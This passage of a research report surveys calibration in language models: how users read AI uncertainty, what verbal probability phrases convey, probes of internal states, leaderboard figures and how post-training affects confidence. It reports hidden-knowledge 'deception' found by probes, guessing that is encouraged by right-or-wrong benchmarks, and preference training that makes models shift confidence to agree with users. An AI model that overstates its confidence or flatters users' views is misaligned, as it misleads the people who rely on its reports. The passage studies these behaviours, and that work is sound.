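| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The users' estimates were also worse calibrated than the models' confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did no better. For GPT-3.5, their calibration error was 0.289, compared with 0.292 for everyone else.

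The choice of questions probably exaggerates this overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who expected the models' usual accuracy would overestimate how well they did on this set, even if that expectation was reasonable for everyday questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain the weak discrimination as easily, because the range of confidence gave users plenty of differences to detect.

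In the second experiment, the other 179 participants read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations were long, short, or reduced to the answer and the expression of certainty. Participants gave higher estimates when the wording was more certain, but also when the explanation was longer, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, with no clear evidence of a difference. Low AUROCs are to be expected here because the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence.

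Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matches its confidence by keeping only the estimates where the two happened to agree. The calibration and discrimination of users' estimates improved. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, however, because a user who knows that an answer is doubtful still needs another way to find the right one. Participants agreed with the model in 82% of responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

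The models in this study are old, and newer ones may express doubt differently. In more recent work, people still react only slightly to signs of uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received an explanation of an AI system's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Participants' average confidence in their own decisions was almost the same in all three groups, between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale. That confidence fell from about 5.9 to 5.6 when the system's certainty was low.

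### Putting numbers on "likely" and "maybe"

Matching wording to confidence requires knowing what probability a phrase conveys, which psychologists have studied for more than fifty years. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people interpret five expressions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", similarly enough for standard scales in medicine and intelligence work. Language models translate such phrases into numbers much as people do, but their prior beliefs about a statement distort the result, so they can give the same phrase different probabilities in different sentences.

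*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses average human ratings of 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", to choose the phrase that fits a model's confidence. A model whose samples agree 60% of the time would use a phrase that people take to mean about 60%.

An average rating hides the fact that people disagree about a phrase, and that one person may use it for a range of probabilities. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, therefore represent each phrase by a distribution. "Maybe", for example, could be a Beta(2, 2) distribution, a symmetrical curve that peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. With five equal bins, an answer marked "maybe" contributes to each of them as follows:

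| Confidence bin | Weight of one "maybe" |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.10 |

If w_nb is the weight of answer n in bin b, and y_n is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the accuracy in the bin is

acc(b) = Σ_n w_nb · y_n / Σ_n w_nb

The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary ECE. Because each answer counts towards several bins, the result depends less on the number of bins.

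Wang and colleagues applied the method to radiologists' reports as well as language models, using a survey of how radiologists interpret such phrases. To correct a miscalibrated writer, they calculate how much the calibration error would change if one phrase replaced another. They then look for the set of replacements that lowers the error most without greatly changing how often the writer uses each phrase. For example, they might advise the writer to change 30% of uses of "likely" to "maybe".

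This is easier to follow than a change to a number the writer never stated. But the method picks the 30% at random, so, as with Platt scaling, readers can't tell which of the "likely" answers to doubt.

### Recovering the answer from internal states

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as the answer the model is about to give. Users of most commercial services can't run a probe because they don't have access to the activations.

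Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, tested how early the answer appears in the activations. Rana asked four small open models 2,256 factual questions with 62 possible answers, all of them countries, cities, languages or sports. At every layer, Rana recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. The average for all the training questions to which the model gave answer a is that answer's centroid:

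c_a = (1/|Q_a|) · Σ_q h_q

Here Q_a is the set of those questions, |Q_a| is its size, and h_q is the list of activations for question q. Rana defines readability as the share of test questions whose activations lie nearest the centroid of the answer the model gave. The test questions are about different people, places and films from the training questions. Before measuring distances, Rana rescales the activations so that a few very large numbers don't dominate.

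| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the jump (share of layers) | 47% | 71% | 62% | 62% |
| Readability one layer before the jump | 32% | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Readability at the jump | 71% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| Highest readability | 94% | 92% | 92% | 86% |

In every model, readability jumps within a single layer, about half to two thirds of the way through. Random matching would give 6% to 8%, and a version that used only the spelling of the question reached 11% to 18%, so spelling cues such as Japanese-sounding names explain little of the result. A country's centroid learned from questions about people's citizenship also identifies that country in questions about towns or films. But the jump was much smaller for sports, the only answers that aren't names, and nobody knows whether the same holds for long or open-ended answers.

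A probe can succeed by relying on information that the model does not use. Rana tested for this by taking wrongly answered questions and shifting their activations from the centroid of the wrong answer to that of the right one. Near the end of the network, this made the model give the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases, while random shifts of the same size did so in 2% to 4%. Before the jump, shifting toward the right answer almost never worked. A late shift might write the answer directly into the output, so the contrast between layers is better evidence that the model uses this information than the late success rate alone.

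Because the models in this study always chose the most likely token, high readability means that a probe can recover the model's top answer, but it doesn't show that a probe can recover the whole distribution. The results on near misses come closer to showing that. Rana counts a wrong answer as a near miss if, when the question is multiple choice, the model picks the right option in at least three of four orderings of the options. At the jump, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest for near misses, and between fourth and eighth nearest for other errors.

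That ranking separated near misses from other errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.66 for the model's confidence in its reply. Ranking the same candidates by the model's final token probabilities worked about as well as using the centroids (0.77 to 0.82), so the probe added little information beyond the output distribution. Both rankings require knowing the right answer, so they can help study errors but not detect them. Only 6% of the smallest model's errors were near misses, compared with about 5% expected from random choices among four options.

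### When a probe is right and the output is wrong

Rana's centroids follow the answer a model gives, whether or not it is true. When Rana built centroids from the true answers instead, they identified the true answer in 61% to 75% of questions, compared with 86% to 94% for the given answer at the same depth. The models answered 48% to 67% of the plainly worded questions correctly, so their activations may indicate the true answer slightly more often than their replies do.

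Many researchers have looked for this extra knowledge by training probes directly on whether an answer is correct. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared such probes with the models' own output probabilities, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early open models. The accuracies for GPT-J were:

| Method | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | SciQ (science exam questions) | CREAK (true or false claims) |
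|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Most disagreements between the probe and the output arose because one of them was uncertain, so they don't show that the model encodes the truth but states something else. In some, the model put a high probability on a wrong answer while the probe, which was better calibrated, stayed near 50%. In others, the probe did better on some questions and the output did better on different ones, which is why averaging them helped on SciQ. Liu and colleagues use "deception", without implying intent, for cases in which the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong. They found a significant number of these only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors.

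The comparison also favours the probe because the probe learns from labelled examples of the task and the model gets none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on such examples, its outputs beat the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe remained 1.7 points better on BoolQ. The original model's outputs were no better than chance on CREAK, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the results. Some of the apparent hidden knowledge may therefore come from the probe's training or from a poor prompt.

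Later studies disagree about how much more information about the correct answer a model's activations contain than its output does. Rana cites several that found a gap, and one that found almost none on benchmarks such as MMLU. Rana also cites a 2026 study which concludes that internal states mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and only indirectly whether it is true. If so, a probe trained to detect correctness may in practice detect recall. It would work when the model has to guess an obscure fact, but would fail on a popular misconception, which the model recalls as easily as a fact. Q3, where the model gave the same wrong option in nine of ten samples, could be an example of such a failure.

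A probe that tracks familiarity or the style of one dataset may also fail on new subjects. Rana's transfer tests don't settle this. Centroids from one type of question identified the model's answer in 76% to 91% of questions of other types, but the tests didn't check whether that answer was true. Liu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each dataset, so their accuracies apply to new questions of the kind each probe was trained on. Before relying on a probe to catch errors in medicine, for example, a developer would need to test it on medical answers already marked right or wrong, including confident mistakes.

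## Are more accurate models better calibrated?

Early results suggested that calibration would improve as models grew. Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests. They used the probabilities the models assigned to the option letters as the measure of confidence. Larger models had lower calibration error, and worked examples in the prompt reduced it further.

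When Kadavath and colleagues compared tasks instead of models, however, they found no noticeable correlation between calibration error and accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counted as 0 and a perfect score as 1. They also found that replacing one answer option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

### Better ranking without better calibration

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) compared 14 chat models from several developers on up to 6,000 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets. They measured confidence as the probability of the option letter in the model's reply. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. Accuracy correlated only weakly with ECE (−0.21) but strongly with AUROC (0.83). In the published version, Plaut and colleagues (2025) added a fifteenth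 model and found the same pattern.

Both results can hold because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, while ECE depends on their values. In Plaut and colleagues' example, a model that assigns confidence 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one ranks its answers perfectly but is miscalibrated. Post-training can raise all of a model's confidences while leaving their order mostly intact, and the size of the increase may differ between developers for reasons unrelated to their models' accuracy.

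Ranking probably improves with accuracy because a weak model is guessing most of the time. Falcon 7B, the least accurate of the 14, was right on 29.1% of questions and had an AUROC of 0.518. If most of its right answers were lucky guesses, its probabilities could not have distinguished them from its wrong guesses. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate, was right on 86.6% and had an AUROC of 0.855. The trend has exceptions. Mixtral, for example, was more accurate than the smaller Llama 3 model (69.0% against 58.6%) but had a lower AUROC (0.616 against 0.712).

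The evidence that accuracy and calibration are unrelated is weak because it comes from only 14 models. The measured correlation of −0.21 is compatible with a true value from about −0.67 to 0.36, so more accurate models could be moderately better calibrated.

Good ranking is useful even without calibration. Plaut and colleagues let the models abstain, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worthwhile when p − c(1 − p) is above zero, which means

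p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 0.5 when c = 1 and 0.67 when c = 2. An overconfident model would answer too often with these thresholds, so Plaut and colleagues used 20 questions with known answers to choose a threshold for each model. This improved scores substantially compared with always answering.

### Fewer errors leave less room for miscalibration

Calibration error tends to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, even if confidence carries no information. Suppose a model states 100% for every answer. All its answers then fall in one bin, and

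ECE = 1 − accuracy

In the four-question example, two of the four most common answers are wrong, so this model would have an ECE of 0.5. If only one were wrong, the ECE would be 0.25. A model that is right 99% of the time would get an excellent ECE of 0.01, although its confidence is the same on its wrong answers as on its right ones. More generally, if a model isn't underconfident in any bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so the ECE can't exceed 1 − accuracy.

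The Brier score shrinks in the same way. If a model gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, its Brier score falls from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to about 0.01 at 99%. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it is 0.5 for any constant confidence.

This effect can make larger models look better calibrated than they are. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on MMLU. The figures below are for the chat versions, with confidence taken from the probabilities of the option letters.

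| Family and sizes | Wrong answers, smaller and larger model | ECE, smaller and larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 30.9%, 20.7% | 0.167, 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B, 30B) | 27.0%, 16.8% | 0.242, 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 27B) | 41.9%, 25.5% | 0.421, 0.245 |

In every family, the larger model has a lower ECE, by 35%, 43% and 42%. Its share of wrong answers is also lower, by 33%, 38% and 39%, so most of the improvement in ECE is what one would expect from fewer errors alone.

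The differences between families also help explain why Plaut and colleagues found so little correlation. The larger Gemma model was more accurate than the smaller Llama model, yet its ECE was much higher. The base versions of these models were far better calibrated, with ECEs between 0.04 and 0.10. Among the base models, the larger one was slightly better calibrated in the Llama and Qwen families and worse in the Gemma family.

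### Changing the difficulty but not the task

Question difficulty can distort a comparison between models even when their accuracy is far from perfect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their analysis plan and asked 11 models to state their confidence as a number. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

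This average combines overconfidence on some question sets with underconfidence on others. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. The LSAT result warrants some caution because Michael and colleagues kept only the 86 of 230 questions for which every model gave a usable response.

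Such question sets also differ in subject and format, so Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. They give the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and ask it to guess the age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a guess k and a margin r, US life tables give the true probability:

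P = Σ S_i · q_i, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here S_i is the chance that someone of that sex who has reached the given age lives to age i, and q_i is the chance that a person aged i dies at that age. We can therefore check calibration against a known probability instead of a single right or wrong mark.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but confidence rose by only 46. If confidence rose linearly with the true probability between these two margins, the two would match at about 66%, and the models would be overconfident below that level and underconfident above it. Such a model could look better or worse calibrated depending on which questions a researcher chose.

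LifeEval also shows how much calibration can differ between models with almost the same accuracy. The last column gives the increase in overconfidence as questions get harder. A value of 0 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy does, and a value near 1 means that confidence barely changes.

| Model | Mean true probability | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Effect of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
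| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

ECE varies more than tenfold among these six models, while their accuracy differs by at most 1.5 points. Even the best possible guesses would be only 56.8% accurate, so accuracy could not vary much. Claude Haiku 3 stated about the same confidence whether its answer had to be right within one year or within 20.

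The better-calibrated models are mostly newer and generally more capable, which suggests that calibration may improve with general ability even when accuracy on the test hardly changes. All five models marketed as reasoning models had lower ECEs than all six chat models. Across questions, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

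LifeEval is an unusually favourable test in one respect, because the prompt shows how hard each question is, whereas a question about an obscure politician does not. The models may also have seen the life tables in training, although this should have helped their guesses as well as their confidence.

### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

How researchers ask for confidence can matter as much as which model they ask. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer in two ways, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and then asked how likely it was to be right. They used P(True), a stated percentage, and a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". On MMLU, the average increases when the answer appeared as the model's own were:

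| Method | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Verbal scale | 0.268 | 0.261 |

The increase also occurs in stronger models. For stated percentages, it was larger in the bigger Qwen model (0.354) than in the smaller one (0.195), though in the Llama family the smaller model had the larger increase. GPT-5.2's confidence rose by 0.076 with P(True), 0.112 with percentages and 0.222 with the verbal scale.

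In the MMLU test, the researchers put each of the four options into the model's reply in turn, including those it would never have chosen. This placement was no evidence that an option was right, so higher confidence in it was a mistake. In normal use, a capable model's choice of an answer is some evidence for it, so a modest increase in confidence would be reasonable. But the models were also overconfident in their own answers on mathematics problems and on a version of MMLU without options, where ECE was higher by 0.063 to 0.181 on average. Prompt wording may explain a little of the difference, since the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

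Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This requires only the follow-up question and often improved calibration considerably, but the models' confidence was still incoherent. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers were presented as the user's, and between 198% and 315% when they were presented as the model's.

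The choice of method can reverse a comparison between two models. In the chat format, the larger Llama model had a lower ECE with P(True) than the smaller one (0.113 against 0.233), but a slightly higher ECE with the verbal scale (0.451 against 0.441). Both methods also gave much larger errors than the option letters did, partly because three of every four answers the models judged were wrong. Calibration figures from different methods therefore can't be ranked together.

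### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard is the broadest public record of calibration for models in use in late 2026. Each model answers 2,500 expert-level questions and states its confidence in each answer. The leaderboard reports RMS calibration error, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does.

Two entries on the December 2026 leaderboard have almost identical accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51 percentage points. At that accuracy, a model that always stated 100% confidence would have an error of about 54 points, so the second entry is only slightly better calibrated than such a model. The most accurate entry, at 54.80%, has an error of 39 points.

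Across the whole leaderboard, calibration error falls as accuracy rises. The ten most accurate entries with a calibration figure have an average accuracy of 42% and an average calibration error of 44, while the ten least accurate have an average accuracy of 5% and an average error of 83. But as a share of the error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it always stated 100% confidence, the average falls only from 87% to 76%. Most of the apparent improvement in calibration comes from the more accurate models giving fewer wrong answers.

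The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists some of Scale's results by model as of February 2026. This report adds the last column for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.90% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.44% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.64% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.37% | 67 | 76 |
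| GLM 4.5 | 8.32% | 79 | 92 |

Gemini was much more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 but had a higher calibration error, and it came closer than any other model in the table to always being certain. Calibration has also improved unevenly over time. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) had already reported that these two models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors.

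The way the exam was built exaggerates overconfidence. Contributors could submit a question for review only if several leading models failed it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% confidence to 100 answers and gets 70 right. If only the 30 questions it missed go into the exam, it will have 70% confidence and zero accuracy on them. Later models weren't used to select the questions, but they are affected to the extent that they miss the same ones. Errors in the answer key can also exaggerate overconfidence, because a confident right answer may be marked wrong. The encyclopedia article cites a July 2025 investigation by the research organization FutureHouse, which suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Scale has since replaced some questions in an updated version of the exam.

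### Abstention and hallucination rates

Other current evaluations don't ask for confidence and instead record whether a model declines to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives nothing for refusals, on a scale from −100 to 100. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct:

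hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The gap between the two implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong, so it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came next with 8%. A small model can get a low rate by declining most questions, and a model that declined all of them would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0.

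Earlier results also show accuracy and abstention diverging:

- At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. Claude 4.1 Opus led because it hallucinated less, while models from OpenAI and xAI relied more on accuracy.
- In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis measured the highest accuracy, 57%, for GPT-5.5, but its net score was only 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro was no more accurate and scored 33.
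- Claude Fable 5 was first in accuracy but fifteenth in avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on its release.
- Later in 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 with lower accuracy.

The October 2026 update removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Fable 5.2's progress is therefore probably greater than its lead over these earlier figures.

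A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated. For example, a model might have a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, and 60% confidence in each answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 0.5, so the model should answer every question. It would get about 60 right and 40 wrong, for a net score of about 20 and a hallucination rate of 100%, despite being perfectly calibrated. Abstention shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below a threshold, and developers can move that threshold without changing the model's confidence.

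*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, but this figure measures only accuracy. On another factual test, 100Q-Hard, the model was right on 60.1% of questions and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, the added wrong answers slightly outnumbered the added right ones.

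## How do training and reasoning change calibration?

The base models in the previous section were far better calibrated on MMLU than their chat versions. Base training rewards a model for predicting text. The chat versions also went through post-training, which rewards answers that people prefer or that pass a program's check.

### Why predicting text rewards calibration

Developers train a base model to minimize its average loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next in the training text. This is the log score, a strictly proper scoring rule, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Take a group of questions with two possible answers, where a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

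−0.6 ln(0.7) − 0.4 ln(0.3) = 0.696

Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673, so training tends to remove the overconfidence.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply similar reasoning to whole outputs. They consider multiplying the probability of every output above some threshold probability by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is the total probability the model gives the outputs above the threshold minus their share of real text. If the two differ, a small change in s lowers the loss. Having the two match is a weak form of calibration, since a model that gave every output the same probability would also achieve it.

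A calibrated base model can still make many errors, because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be inferred from patterns in the training text. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

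### From tokens to meanings

Calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee calibrated confidence in answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) grouped a model's sampled answers by meaning and measured its confidence as the share of samples that agree. They found that base models are often calibrated by this measure, and proposed an explanation.

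The explanation starts from a small change to the model. Suppose its most common answer has confidence c on some group of questions and is right on a fraction a of them. Multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by e^t and rescale. The average loss changes by

ln(1 − c + c·e^t) − a·t

At t = 0 the slope is c − a, so some small change lowers the loss unless confidence equals accuracy. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best change multiplies the wordings' probabilities by 0.64, which brings confidence down to 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind, chosen separately for each level of confidence, can lower its loss. They call this condition local loss optimality. A model can meet it and still be far from the best possible one, because the condition only rules out improvement from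 these particular adjustments.

They then assume that base training finds any improvement that is easy to learn. An adjustment such as making "Paris" answers less likely overall isn't always easy, because a model writes one token at a time. It has to change the probability of the first word, which may be "The" or "It's", before it has named any city. The model can do this if it can predict from the question alone how its answers will be spread over the possible meanings. Predicting this doesn't require knowing which answer is right. Only the link between calibration and local loss optimality is fully proved. The other steps are supported by proofs of weaker statements and by the experiments.

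The argument leads to three predictions:

- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated over meanings.
- Post-training with rewards or preferences can break this calibration, because it no longer minimizes the log score.
- Chain-of-thought reasoning can break it too, because a model usually can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They used up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models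 were no better calibrated, although they had been in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests.

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. Three versions of one Mistral model help separate the stages of post-training. The version with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same loss as base training to examples of good responses, stayed fairly well calibrated. The version that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, was significantly miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2026 conference version that "instruction-tuning procedures" break calibration, which is a somewhat broader claim than this evidence supports.

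Reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. For example, if the top answer made up 70% of the samples on every question and was always right, confidence would be 0.7 and accuracy 1, a gap of 0.3. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems, where many lines of reasoning ended in the same wrong answer.

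To test the mechanism more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how each model's answers would be distributed. The better these predictions were, the lower the model's calibration error, as the theory implies. The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text. On popular misconceptions, a base model's probabilities may reflect how often people repeat a claim rather than whether it is true.

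### Why rewarding correct answers narrows the spread

Suppose a model can't tell the questions in a group apart, and answer A is right on 60% of them and answer B on the other 40%. The model gives A with probability π, and each right answer earns one point. Its expected reward is

0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π

The expected accuracy of a single sample keeps rising until π = 1, whereas the log score is best at π = 0.6. Moving from 0.6 to 1 raises accuracy from 52% to 60%, but it worsens calibration because all the samples now agree, so sample agreement is 1.0 for answers that are right 60% of the time.

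In practice, training may stop before this point, but Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that repeated updates still turn slight advantages into near certainty. They argue that DPO has a similar effect because it rewards a wider gap between preferred and rejected responses, whatever the true frequencies are.

The best-known evidence is a pair of diagrams from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense wrote that standard training still degrades calibration, and that training on human preferences can make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user.

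Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, measured calibration after each training stage of Olmo2-7B, an open model whose developers published a version from each stage. With average token probability as the confidence, ECE on TriviaQA was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. When they instead used the base model's probabilities for the final model's answers, ECE was only 0.027. Most of the increase in Olmo2's calibration error therefore seems to have come during SFT, which raised the Mistral model's error little. The two studies measured confidence differently, which may explain the disagreement.

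Xie and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data. Qwen's developers had already trained this model with reinforcement learning, so the first row doesn't show a base model. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. The figures are averages over seven tasks.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
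| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degraded the model's confidence, but ECE fell slightly under both. Higher accuracy explains most of the fall. GRPO, for example, raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and lowered ECE by 2.8. AUROC hardly changed under GRPO and fell under DPO, so neither method made confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

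The SFT training data covered all seven test tasks and included examples of judging whether an answer was right, so the model could learn how reliable its answers were on those tasks. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary instruction examples improve calibration. The improvement did make it easier to control how often a system built by Xie and colleagues looked up documents, which it did whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the original model, the system looked up documents for 25% to 31% of questions at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, because nearly all confidences were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same range of thresholds gave lookup rates from 1.6% to 83.5%.

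### Right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test models also encourages overconfident answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. On Q4 in the four-question example, a randomly sampled answer is right three times in ten, so answering gains 0.3 points on average.

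Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine of them, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower under its rubric than a fairly good answer that contains false statements.

The incentive changes when a wrong answer costs k points. As in the abstention test in the previous section, answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). With k = 1, guessing on Q4 loses 0.4 points on average. To set a chosen threshold t, the grader solves t = k/(1 + k) for the penalty, which gives k = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, 0.75 requires 3, and 0.9 requires 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which appears to be a slip.)

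Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state the threshold in the instructions. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers often can outscore one that answers rarely, or the reverse, depending on the penalty the grader chose. Stating it lets one model do best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is above the threshold. Testers can check whether a model does this by comparing its right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking for a confidence number.

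The argument explains why models guess when they could abstain, but not why they state high confidence, since right-or-wrong grading doesn't score the stated confidence. It also assumes that developers tune their models to do well on these benchmarks, which is plausible but can't be proved mathematically.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, score the stated number directly. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers and states a confidence q. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

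R = y − (q − y)²

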